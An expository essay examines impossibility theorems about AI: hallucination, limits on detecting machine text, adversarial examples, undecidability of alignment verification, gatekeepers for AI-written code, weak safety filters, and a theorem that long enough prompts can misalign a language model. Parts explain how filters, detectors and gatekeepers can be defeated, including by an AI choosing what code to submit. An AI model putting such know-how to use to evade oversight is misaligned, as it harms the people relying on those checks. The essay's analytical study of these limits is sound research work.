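Headlines often present this work as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and Vempala warn against that reading in their introduction, and Kalai and colleagues head a paragraph "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". They describe a system that never hallucinates: it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. (Proofs of inevitability by diagonalisation, a method from computability theory, rest on other assumptions.)

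The database system can avoid errors because it is not calibrated. A calibrated base model produces "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in its training text, and people rarely write that they don't know someone's birthday. A model that abstains whenever it lacks a fact must therefore depart from the distribution of human text, which increases its δ. The last two models in the table depart in a similar way, by giving less information about the people they lack data on. The theorem therefore shows that a model cannot both match its training text and avoid errors on arbitrary facts. Post-training can give up that match to reduce errors.

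Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants keep hallucinating because of how developers grade them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right then earns 0.01 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would beat abstaining only if the guess had more than a 90% chance of being right. This argument is also generic, since it applies equally to a student taking an exam.

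### Experiments on singletons and miscalibration

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how singleton rate, miscalibration and hallucination vary together. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They controlled the singleton rate by changing how often facts were repeated.

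As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. If the bound were the singleton rate alone, it would have required a hallucination rate of nearly 100% at the top end, so miscalibration must account for the remaining 50 percentage points or so. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, but they measured it across many bands of probability, whereas δ uses a single threshold. They say they treat the bound as a guide and do not strictly check it.

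They then deliberately increased miscalibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed. Counting 312 of the 5,000 training facts one extra time halved the hallucination rate in some settings. The extra weight made the model overconfident about those facts, so it produced them more often and recombined fragments into false statements less often.

Finally, they fine-tuned four small transformers on 10,000 synthetic biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again went with less hallucination. For T5-Small, at a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%, while accuracy when prompted for a specific fact stayed about the same. Ordinary training kept improving that accuracy but left hallucination high.

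The two GPT-2 models, which have the decoder-only design of most current chatbots, responded differently. Late repetition increased their hallucination rate, and early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. The bound assumes nothing about architecture, so it cannot explain this difference. But the link between singletons and hallucination appeared even in the bigram models, which are only tables of counts, as we would expect if the link comes from fitting data with many rare facts.

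### Detecting machine-written text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can tell machine text from human text. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of the two kinds of text. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines TV as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

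A detector gives each text a score and flags those above some threshold. By the definition of TV, the share of machine texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, for example, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts catches at most 21% of machine texts. The standard summary of performance over all thresholds is the AUROC, the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, with ties counting half. It is the area under the curve of correct flags against false flags. That curve lies below the line x + TV, cut off at 1, and the area under the cut-off line gives

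AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At TV = 0.2 this is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Sadasivan and colleagues say themselves that the result holds for any two distributions. Suppose that one coin lands heads 60% of the time and another 40%. Their distance is 0.2, so nobody who sees a single toss can tell which coin it was with an AUROC above 0.68. (The best achievable score here is 0.6. Sadasivan and colleagues construct other pairs of distributions that reach the bound exactly.)

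The main reply, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), is that a detector often has many samples from the same source, such as all the posts of one social media account. With 25 independent tosses, the distance between the two coins grows from 0.2 to 0.69, and with 100 tosses to 0.96, at which point the bound is above 0.99. The number of samples required grows as 1/TV², so halving the single-sample distance roughly quadruples the number required. In an experiment with a simple word-count detector, using two passages from the same source instead of one raised the AUROC from 73% to 97%.

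Sadasivan and colleagues answer that real samples are often not independent, since sentences in one document are related, and that a teacher can't ask a student for several versions of an essay. In the extreme case, 100 copies of one toss give no more information than the original. Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem covers dependent samples but requires more samples.

Both sides' theorems hold for coins, so the dispute depends on facts about text, namely how far apart human and machine text are and how many nearly independent samples a detector gets. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated the distance between human and machine text for four sizes of GPT-2. There are far too many possible texts to estimate their probabilities one by one, so they merged the vocabulary into five groups of tokens and compared sequences of groups. The estimated distance fell as the models grew. But merging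 tokens can hide differences and cannot create them, so the true distance may be much larger. The impossibility argument works only if the true distance is small. Developers can also increase the distance by watermarking, which builds a hidden statistical pattern into a model's output.

Another objection, from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, is that computers choose tokens with pseudorandom numbers, which a short seed determines completely. A model can therefore produce only a limited collection of texts, and a human is extremely unlikely to write any of them. That puts the true distance near 1 and makes the bound vacuous. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that no efficient detector can exploit this without the seed, and they prove that the bound still holds for efficient detectors, up to a negligible correction, if the pseudorandom generator is secure. Both arguments would also apply to a program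 that simulates coin tosses.

### Adversarial examples for any classifier

Theorems this general existed before chatbots. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, changed very slightly so that a classifier labels it differently. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved that every classifier has such examples if the data have a certain form.

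They assume that each image comes from a list of d random numbers, drawn independently from the bell curve, which a generator turns into pixels. The generator must be smooth: moving the list by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance. The main tool is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. It implies that if a region contains at least half of the bell-curve probability, then nearly all the remaining probability lies within a short distance of that region. When no label covers more than half of the images, the images with any other label form such a region, so most images lie close to one with a different label. The share of images that a change of size η or less can push into another class is at least

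1 − √(π/2) × exp(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L this is 83%. If L is 1, d is 10,000, and images are scaled to the same average length as the lists, that change is only about 2% of a typical image's length.

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, which could be a neural network, the most probable label of a noisy classifier or a person. Replacing it changes nothing, so the useful test is to replace the data. The conclusion no longer follows if the generator makes sudden jumps, and it is weak if d is small. Fawzi and colleagues use the result to argue that if people really do resist small changes to images, then no smooth generator with a very large d can describe natural images.

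On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the bound implies that changing an image by at most 10% of its length is enough to change the classifier's answer for a quarter of the images. In the paper's experiments, a change of 0.02% was enough for a strong network of the time. Training on adversarial examples raised this to 0.2%, but also raised the network's ordinary error rate from 3.9% to 16%. Even the improved network was about 50 times more fragile than the theorem requires. Either most of that fragility came from something other than the limit that applies to every classifier, such as how the networks were built and trained, or the bound is loose.

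The theorem does not apply directly to prompts. Tokens are discrete, so a version for language models would first need a distance between texts and a text generator that is smooth in that distance.

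## Reading impossibility proofs from computability and cryptography

The theorems about hallucination, text detection and adversarial examples all concern probabilities. Computability theory, the study of what programs can compute, mostly does not use them. Its impossibility proofs assume only that some program produces the output. Many of them use diagonalisation, an argument Georg Cantor used in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

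### Diagonalisation

We start with a list of programs that each answer every question with a whole number, and we number the questions too. The list might begin like this.

| Program | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: doubles the question's number | **0** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1: squares it | 0 | **1** | 4 | 9 |
| 2: always answers 7 | 7 | 7 | **7** | 7 |
| 3: adds 3 to it | 3 | 4 | 5 | **6** |
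| *Diagonal number plus 1* | 1 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| *Largest number on or above the diagonal, plus 1* | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 |

We now define the correct answer to each question as the diagonal number (in bold) plus 1. Program 0 is then wrong on question 0, program 1 is wrong on question 1, and so on down the list, however long it is. A program can still be right on other questions, as program 0 is on question 1.

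The programs make errors more often against the last row. Its answer to question 3 differs from those of programs 0 to 3, and its answer to question 50 would differ from those of programs 0 to 50. Each program is therefore wrong on the question with its own number and on all of the infinitely many questions after it.

If a program can generate the list, another program can compute either of the last two rows. So a program that makes no errors exists, but it isn't on the list.

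### Every program is wrong about something

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, apply this argument to language models. They define a language model as a total computable function, a program that answers every input after finitely many steps. A hallucination is any answer that differs from a "ground truth" function, which assigns one correct answer to each input. Their theorem covers any list of language models that a program can generate. For each such list, there is a computable ground truth for which every model on the list hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. A list can have a single entry, so every language model has such a ground truth.

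The proof also covers models that are trained, because each stage of a model's training gets its own row in the table. If the training questions come in order, the model in row 50 has been trained on the answers to at most questions 0 to 49, and the proof defines the answer to question 50 afterwards.

The theorem is generic, because its proof also works for a list of spreadsheets or search engines. If a spreadsheet doubles numbers and the ground truth is "twice the number, plus 1", the spreadsheet is wrong on every input. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to probabilistic models by choosing a ground truth that makes the most probable answer wrong. A noisy classifier with three labels gives its most probable label a probability of at least one third, so it would be wrong on that input at least a third of the time.

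The proof's implications for real errors depend on the order of its quantifiers. It fixes the models first and then chooses facts that contradict them. If we fix the facts first, a program without errors may exist, as it does for addition. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a version in which a single ground truth contradicts every computable model. That ground truth can't be computable, because the program that computed it would be one of the models.

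The theorem by Xu and colleagues rules out eliminating hallucination only for a system that has to be right about every computable function. They conclude more broadly that nobody can eliminate it in the real world, because their formal world is part of the real one. But the answers to questions people ask chatbots, such as those about sharks or airline refunds, don't depend on what the chatbot says. Xu and colleagues themselves note that a model that never answers makes no errors, and that the theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the ground truth from a source other than its training examples, such as a database.

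Some of their results use stronger assumptions to reach stronger conclusions. One concerns listing all strings of length *n* over a two-letter alphabet. There are 2^*n* of these strings, more than a billion at *n* = 30, so a system whose running time grows only polynomially with *n* must fail once *n* is large enough. This result is about a specific task and relies on models' limited running time, though a person working by hand would fail too.

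### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the theorem and infers from the infinitely many errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". This doesn't follow. Suppose users ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. A program that answers questions 0 to 19 correctly and all later ones wrongly makes infinitely many errors, but users see one only about once in a million questions.

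Suzuki and colleagues prove that in principle, for any ground truth, any distribution of questions and any target above zero, enough training data will almost certainly bring the probability of an error below the target. The training questions must come from the same distribution as the users' questions, and the training answers must be correct.

The proof uses a lookup table. The learner stores every question it has seen with its answer, and returns an empty string for anything else. Very long questions have little total probability, because the probabilities of all lengths sum to one. Only finitely many questions are shorter, so a large enough sample contains nearly all the ones that users are likely to ask.

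The impossibility theorem and the theorem of Suzuki and colleagues can both hold for the same lookup table. The first is about how many questions the table gets wrong, which is infinitely many however much data it has stored. The second is about the total probability of those questions, which shrinks as the data grows.

The positive theorem is as generic as the negative one and no more informative about how often real models err. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and the lookup table may need training data covering a large share of them. Suzuki and colleagues show that no learner can avoid this exponential growth in data as strings get longer unless we assume something about the ground truth. With too little data, every learner is wrong at least half the time on average for some ground truth and some distribution.

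Their theorem does settle a question of cause. When a chatbot often gives wrong answers, diagonalisation can't be the explanation, because it is compatible with any error rate above zero. The cause must be the data or the algorithm. (The bound based on facts that appear once in the training data does give a rate.)

Suzuki and colleagues note that engineers who compress data routinely accept errors of arbitrarily small probability. Whether such errors are acceptable in an AI system depends on who chooses the inputs. A guarantee that errors are rare under one distribution of inputs doesn't carry over to someone searching for failures, whose questions come from a different distribution.

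### Limits on a system that may abstain

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong if it may say "I don't know" to the rest. The limit comes from pairs of sets that no program can separate. A standard example uses programs that read their own code:

- Group A contains the programs that print "no" when given their own code.
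- Group B contains the programs that print "yes" when given their own code.

The system has to answer "yes" for every program in A and "no" for every program in B. For all other programs, it may say anything, including "I don't know". If a system does this and always halts, we can change it to print "yes" wherever it would have printed "I don't know". The changed system still meets the requirement, because its answers differ only for programs in neither A nor B.

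If the changed program prints "yes" when given its own code, it belongs to B, so it should have printed "no". If it prints "no", it belongs to A, so it should have printed "yes". So no such program exists, even if it is allowed to abstain on everything outside the two groups.

In Imamura's example, the groups are the provable and the refutable statements of a formal theory of arithmetic. No program that always halts can answer "yes" to all the provable ones and "no" to all the refutable ones, even if it may abstain on the rest. The limit does not apply to arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, because an algorithm can decide every statement of that theory. It also does not apply if the program may run forever on statements that are neither provable nor refutable, since it can then search for a proof or a refutation.

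Imamura writes that the argument uses only input-output behaviour and doesn't estimate how often deployed models err. The argument limits systems that must answer every question in an undecidable domain, so it doesn't rule out a chatbot that abstains on hard questions about arithmetic and is right about everything else.

### Rice's theorem

Safety proofs often start from a 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioral property, such as never printing a certain word, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as being under 1,000 lines long.

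For the property "never prints the forbidden word", the proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose that a checker correctly decides, for every program, whether it ever prints the word.
2. Take any program M and any input w. Write a new program that silently runs M on w and, if M halts, prints the word.
3. The new program prints the word exactly when M halts on w, so the checker's verdict reveals whether M halts.
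4. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this reduction with "harms humans" in place of the forbidden word. Step two requires only a language in which programs can run any other program without a time limit, so it does not depend on neural networks.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to an AGI that can carry out any computation and concludes that no algorithm can certify the safety of such systems "infallibly, completely, and tractably". Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues go further and conclude from the halting problem that sufficiently powerful models will behave unpredictably.

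A proof that no single method can decide whether every program in a class is safe does not show that a particular program in that class is impossible to check. A program that prints "hello" and stops can belong to such a class, yet its behaviour is perfectly predictable. For any one program, a correct algorithm trivially exists, because either the algorithm that always prints "safe" or the one that always prints "unsafe" is right about it, although we may not know which.

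Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite their own code. One theorem states that, for certain rewriting rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a rewrite leaves its safety status unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita claims as a corollary that, for these rules, the question stays undecidable even when the program is known to be safe.

The paper's own example shows that this corollary is false as stated. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an output on every input, and the rewrite removes its output on every input except 0. The rewrite therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so if we know a program is safe, we also know it will lose that safety. The theorem's question is undecidable here only because it also covers programs whose current status we don't know. For some other rewriting rules, the question is undecidable even for programs known to be safe, but proving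 that takes a separate argument.

### All programs or one bounded system

Small changes to the question decide whether an algorithm can answer it.

| Question | Can one algorithm always answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this program, which may be any program at all, safe on every input? | No |
| Does this program stay safe for its first T steps on this input? | Yes, in about T steps |
| Is this network, which always halts, safe on every input of L bits? | Yes, with up to 2ᴸ runs |
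| Does this safety rule hold in every possible finite computer? | No |

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, by Melo and colleagues (2025), starts from the third question. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations. If its input has L bits, a verifier can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and check each output with a "judge" function that returns true or false.

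The method is correct but far too slow for a language model. Beam's vocabulary allows around 7 × 10⁵¹ ten-token prompts. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as it appears and replacing any rejected output with a harmless default. The result is aligned by construction, provided that the judge always halts and is right. They say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

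A token limit guarantees that a chatbot halts, because it ends the loop of writing one token after another. An agent puts the model inside a second loop, in which it acts, reads the result and acts again, and this loop may never end unless it has its own limit. Capping the total number of steps the system can take restores the guarantee. Melo and colleagues point out that halting makes alignment decidable but does not ensure it, so a verifier may well find that the system is misaligned.

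Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues, accepting that an exhaustive search can determine whether a safety rule holds in any one finite system. But by a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety rule holds in every possible finite computer. Trakhtenbrot's proof builds a formula that is true in some finite structure exactly when a chosen program halts, and that structure encodes the program's run.

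Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AGI needs the guarantee for all finite computers, because it might turn itself into any of them. That is true of a system that can acquire unlimited memory. A system with fixed memory can reach only finitely many states, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't apply to it. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they address different questions in the table. Both accept that a finite search can be too long to carry out. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions, so analyzing them all is possible in principle but not in practice.

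The same distinction appears in *No Certificate for Alignment*, where Agarwal (2026) argues that no verifier can be sound (it certifies no misaligned system), complete (it rejects no aligned one) and fast all at once. Agarwal concedes in a remark that deployed language models fall outside Rice's theorem because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. The remaining obstacle for these models is that verifying a neural network is NP-hard, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. This is also true of image classifiers.

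Agarwal's other barrier concerns testing, and its main example is a classifier whose only parameter is a threshold. The classifier outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, is above the threshold, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a finite set of tests can miss the difference. A verifier that reads the threshold can tell them apart, so the argument applies only to black-box testing. Developers can read their model's weights, but whether they can learn enough from them to tell whether it is aligned is a separate problem.

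### Rulebooks for programs written by AI

Coding agents produce arbitrary programs, so the question about all programs is sometimes realistic. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI submits and decides whether to run it. The gatekeeper's rulebook must provide a finite, machine-checkable certificate for every verdict.

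If a program breaks a rule such as "never perform the forbidden operation", the number of steps it takes to do so is a certificate of the violation, because anyone can check it by running the program that far. But no rulebook can certify all the safe programs and only those. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and perform the forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a certificate of its safety would have to prove the conjecture, which has only been checked up to 4 × 10¹⁸.

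Two other rules are harder still. One forbids a program's published output from depending on a secret, and the other requires the program to eventually answer every request. For each rule, no rulebook can certify all the compliant programs or all the violations.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that a particular rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the program would be unsafe, so a rulebook that certifies only safe programs never certifies it. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates.

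A time limit of T steps makes every such rule decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps. The gatekeeper can't always decide faster, because a program can run the gatekeeper's checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any verdict on that program that arrives early enough for it to act within the T steps is wrong. In the worst case, checking a program in advance takes about as long as running it in a sandbox.

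Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for eight steps missed none of the unsafe 4-instruction programs but 30.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction ones. Watching for 128 steps missed none at any length.

The adversary here is more realistic than the one in Xu and colleagues' theorem, because an AI that wanted to get past a gatekeeper could choose what program to submit, whereas an adversary can't choose the facts of the world to contradict a chatbot. A human programmer could also choose what to submit, and the gatekeeper theorem holds for code from either.

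Gatekeepers can avoid the problem by not trying to judge every program. They need only a checkable set that contains every program they must admit and none that they must refuse. For example, the eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects some safe ones.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Rice's theorem holds however much computing power the checker has, whereas cryptography deals with checkers whose power is limited. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that filtering outputs is also infeasible in some settings. The result about prompts requires the filter to use substantially less computation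 than the model, according to lecture notes from MIT (2026).

The theorem relies on the model having more computing power than the filter. Language isn't essential, since any other program could also be guarded by a much weaker one. Many deployed systems meet the condition because developers want filters that add little overhead. But the theorem shows only that some models defeat all such filters, and its result about prompts doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model.

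## Testing a theorem built on a mixture of good and bad text

The proofs from computability theory treat a prompt as an arbitrary input whose content doesn't matter. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Levine and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the prompt as evidence about which kind of text the model is continuing. Its main theorem gives conditions under which some prompt makes a language model behave badly, however rarely the model does so without a prompt.

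In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues state this for any behaviour that has a probability above zero. They infer that an alignment method that makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it can't withstand every prompt. Reward training with a KL penalty is such a method, at least at its ideal optimum. But the proof needs other conditions besides a positive probability, and they determine which systems the theorem covers.

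### Scores and components

In Wolf and colleagues' framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, a function B scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one behaviour, such as politeness or honesty. The score of a model P after a prompt s, written B_P(s), is the average score of the sentences P writes next. If 95% of those sentences score +1 and the rest score −1, the model's score is 0.9.

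Let −1 ≤ γ < 0. A model is γ-prompt-misalignable if, for every ε > 0, some prompt brings its score below γ + ε. The theorem has three hypotheses.

1. The model is a mixture of two distributions over whole texts, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, with a fixed weight α above zero.
2. The component P₋ is always bad, meaning that its score is at most γ after every prompt.
3. P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊. If we draw a text of any length from P₋ and compare the two components' distributions over the next sentence, the KL divergence D(P₋‖P₊) is above β on average.

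In slides for a 2024 conference, Wolf and colleagues justify the mixture by pointing to the training data. A model learns from sources such as GitHub, Reddit and Wikipedia, each with its own distribution over texts. Some sources contain bad behaviour, so we can group those into P₋ and the others into P₊.

This argument supports the first hypothesis but not the second. Suppose the bad source is a web forum where 70% of threads are hostile throughout and 30% are polite throughout. The forum's score is −0.4 without a prompt but close to +1 after a polite opening, so the forum as a whole isn't always bad. Only the hostile threads could serve as P₋, and only if they never turn polite.

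### How a prompt changes the weights

Without a prompt, the bad component has weight α. To find its weight after a prompt s, we divide the probability of s followed by s′ by the probability of s:

P(s′ | s) = [αP₋(s) P₋(s′ | s) + (1 − α)P₊(s) P₊(s′ | s)] / [αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)]

This is again a mixture, w P₋(s′ | s) + (1 − w) P₊(s′ | s), but with a new weight:

w = 1 / [1 + ((1 − α)/α) × P₊(s)/P₋(s)]

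The formula is Bayes' rule, and w is the probability that the prompt came from the bad component. In odds form, w/(1 − w) equals α/(1 − α) times P₋(s)/P₊(s). If α is one in a million and the prompt is ten million times as probable under P₋ as under P₊, the odds become ten to one and w is about 0.91.

The rest of the proof shows that a sufficiently lopsided prompt exists.

1. By the chain rule, log [P₋(s)/P₊(s)] is a sum with one term for each sentence of s. For texts drawn from P₋, the average of each term is a KL divergence, and the third hypothesis puts it above β. The average of the whole sum is therefore above nβ for texts of n sentences.
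2. Some text must reach the average, so there is a text s of n sentences for which P₊(s)/P₋(s) is below e^(−nβ).
3. After this text, 1 − w is below e^(−nβ)/α. Scores lie between −1 and +1, so the model's score differs from that of P₋ by at most 2(1 − w).
4. The score of P₋ is at most γ by the second hypothesis. The model's score is therefore below γ + ε once 2e^(−nβ)/α is no larger than ε.

Solving the last condition for n gives a length of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 2). Wolf and colleagues leave themselves a little more room and state the length, in sentences, as

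(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

If the log ratio doesn't vary too much from text to text, most sufficiently long texts from P₋ have the same effect as the prompt in this proof. But the proof doesn't give a practical way to find such a text, because nobody can draw samples from the bad component of a real model, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge.

The theorem also holds under a weaker version of the third hypothesis. Wolf and colleagues show that the divergence may shrink as the text grows, as long as the total still grows without limit. If it shrinks as β/√n, the total after n sentences is at least β√n, and a guaranteed length of 6.7 sentences becomes about 45. If it shrinks as β/n², the total never exceeds 1.64β. At β = 5 this is 8.2, too little to outweigh a log 1/α of 18, so this proof would fail.

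### The length in numbers

Wolf and colleagues suggest, based on experiments with Llama models, that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives the following lengths, measured in sentences.

| Weight of the bad component | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| log 1/α = 18 (one in 66 million) | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| log 1/α = 30 (one in 11 trillion) | 6.7 | 1.7 |

The lengths are short because each sentence multiplies the odds by a geometric mean of e^β, which is about 148 at β = 5 and 485 million at β = 20. Making the bad component a million times rarer adds only 2.8 sentences at β = 5 and 0.7 at β = 20.

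Sampling several answers and keeping the best one doesn't help much either. In the proof for this case, a bad answer gets through only if all n answers come from P₋, which has probability wⁿ. This can be a good defence against a fixed prompt. With w = 0.9 and 16 answers, the probability is 19%. But adding one more sentence to the prompt at β = 5 raises w to 0.9993 and the probability to 99%. In general, wⁿ is at least 1 − n(1 − w), so the prompt only has to reduce 1 − w by a factor of n. That takes (log n)/β more sentences, which for a thousand answers is 1.4 at β = 5 and 0.35 at β = 20.

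A fixed text that the developer places before the user's prompt can help more. If it comes from P₊, it is evidence for the good component, and the user's text has to outweigh it. The required length therefore grows in proportion to the length of the developer's text. This result needs further assumptions, including an upper limit β′ on the average evidence per sentence for P₊ and an upper limit σ² on the variance of the log ratio per sentence. For a developer's text of L sentences, the prompt needs up to

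(β′/β) L + (σ/β)√(L/δ) + 1

extra sentences, with probability 1 − δ. At β = 20, β′ = 30, σ² = 50 and δ = 0.1, a text of four sentences adds 6 + 2.2 + 1, or about nine sentences, to the guaranteed length.

In a conversation, the model's own replies have the same effect. Early replies probably come from P₊, and they become part of the prompt for later ones. If an assistant refuses a request for an insult, the refusal is evidence that this is a conversation in which assistants refuse. The user then needs more text in total than they would with a single prompt.

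### Replacing the language model

The substitution test shows that the theorem is not generic. If we replace the language model with a noisy classifier, the proof fails at the formula for w, because the formula contains the probabilities of the prompt, P₋(s) and P₊(s), and a classifier assigns no probability to its inputs.

The proof doesn't use tokens, neural networks or human text, so a much simpler system, such as a program that forecasts rain, can take the language model's place. In the program's model, the climate is permanently in either a dry or a wet regime. The chance of rain each day is 10% in the dry regime and 90% in the wet regime, and days are independent within each regime. The wet regime has a prior probability of 0.1%.

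If a dry day scores +1 and a rainy day −1, the wet regime is a component with α = 0.001 that scores −0.8 whatever the earlier weather, so γ = −0.8. The divergence between the regimes is 1.76 per day. With ε = 0.1, the theorem gives a length of 6.03 days, so some seven-day record must bring the forecast's score below −0.7. Five rainy days in a row are in fact enough, because they raise the forecast chance of rain from 10% to 89%.

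The theorem applies to this program and to any other Bayesian mixture predictor of sequences that has an always-bad component. Language models may have the property the theorem depends on, but it would hold equally for a model of DNA or melodies with that property.

Wolf and colleagues write that a limit on prompt length could in theory act as a guardrail, since a better-aligned model needs a longer prompt. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest effective prompt, which may be much shorter. A guardrail needs a lower limit on that length, and this requires a cap on how much evidence one sentence can carry. The forecaster has such a cap. A rainy day multiplies the odds of the wet regime by exactly nine, so three days of weather can't raise that regime's probability above 42%. Text may have no such cap. If some sentence has positive probability under P₋ and zero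 probability under P₊, that sentence alone moves all the weight to P₋.

### A counterexample and its withdrawal

In an online discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the claim in the abstract could not be true in full generality. He also offered a counterexample to the theorem. His model writes one of three sentences:

- "A" with probability 0.8, whatever came before;
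- "C" with probability 0.2, if nothing came before;
- "B" with probability 0.2, if something did.

"C" scores −1, and the other two score +1. Shah took P₊ to be a component that always writes "A", and P₋ to be everything else. The two components never write the same sentence, so the divergence between them is infinite and exceeds any β. Without a prompt, P₋ writes "C" and scores −1. But the full model scores 0.6 without a prompt and +1 after any prompt, so no prompt brings its score near −1.

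A commenter called Lukas replied that the definition requires P₋ to be bad after every prompt. After the prompt "C", Shah's P₋ writes the good sentence "B". Shah had thought P₋ needed to be bad after at least one prompt, and he withdrew the counterexample.

The example also violates the first hypothesis. Shah's model writes "C" followed by "A" with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Neither component ever writes this text, so a mixture of them would give it probability zero. Shah split the distribution over the next sentence into two parts, but the theorem requires splitting the distribution over whole texts. Wolf and colleagues make this distinction in an appendix to the later version.

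Shah wrote that he still didn't feel he had learned anything from the theorem. As he read it, its hypotheses are that bad behaviour is possible after every prompt and that a prompt can always supply more evidence for it, and its conclusion is that enough evidence makes the bad behaviour probable.

Johannes Treutlein, another researcher in the discussion, thought the proof depends on treating the model as a mixture over whole texts, in which it infers from the prompt which component it is in, and on requiring that one component is always bad. He illustrated this with a model that ignores its prompt.

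### A model that ignores its prompt

Treutlein's model draws each new sentence from a bad distribution with probability α and from a good one with probability 1 − α, whatever the prompt contains. Prompting therefore can't misalign the model, even though bad behaviour is possible after every prompt and good and bad sentences can be as different as we like.

The theorem doesn't apply to this model because the model has no always-bad component of fixed, nonzero weight. If a component P₋ has weight c and produces only bad sentences, c can't exceed the probability that the model's first n sentences are all bad, which is αⁿ. If α is 1%, c is at most 0.01 for texts of one sentence, 0.0001 for two and one in ten billion for five. The first hypothesis requires the same weight for texts of every length, and αⁿ approaches zero as n grows, so c would have to be zero.

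The second hypothesis lets P₋ write some good sentences, as long as its average score stays at or below γ. With scores of +1 and −1 and γ = −0.5, at least three quarters of the sentences from P₋ must still be bad after any prompt. When α is 1%, the largest possible weight then shrinks by a factor of at least 18 with each sentence, so it still tends to zero.

The noisy classifier is a model of this kind if we run it repeatedly on the same photograph. It outputs "dog" 1% of the time, regardless of its earlier labels. The always-"dog" part has weight 0.01 for a single label, but 0.01ⁿ for a sequence of n labels.

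In their slides, Wolf and colleagues conclude that some sufficiently long prompt will always misalign a model with frozen weights. Treutlein's model has frozen weights and is a counterexample, so the conclusion needs the theorem's hypotheses. His model would be useless as a chatbot because it couldn't answer a question, but a useful model might use the prompt to identify the question and disregard any part relevant to how it should behave. Treutlein notes that ignoring even some of the prompt's sentences would violate the assumption.

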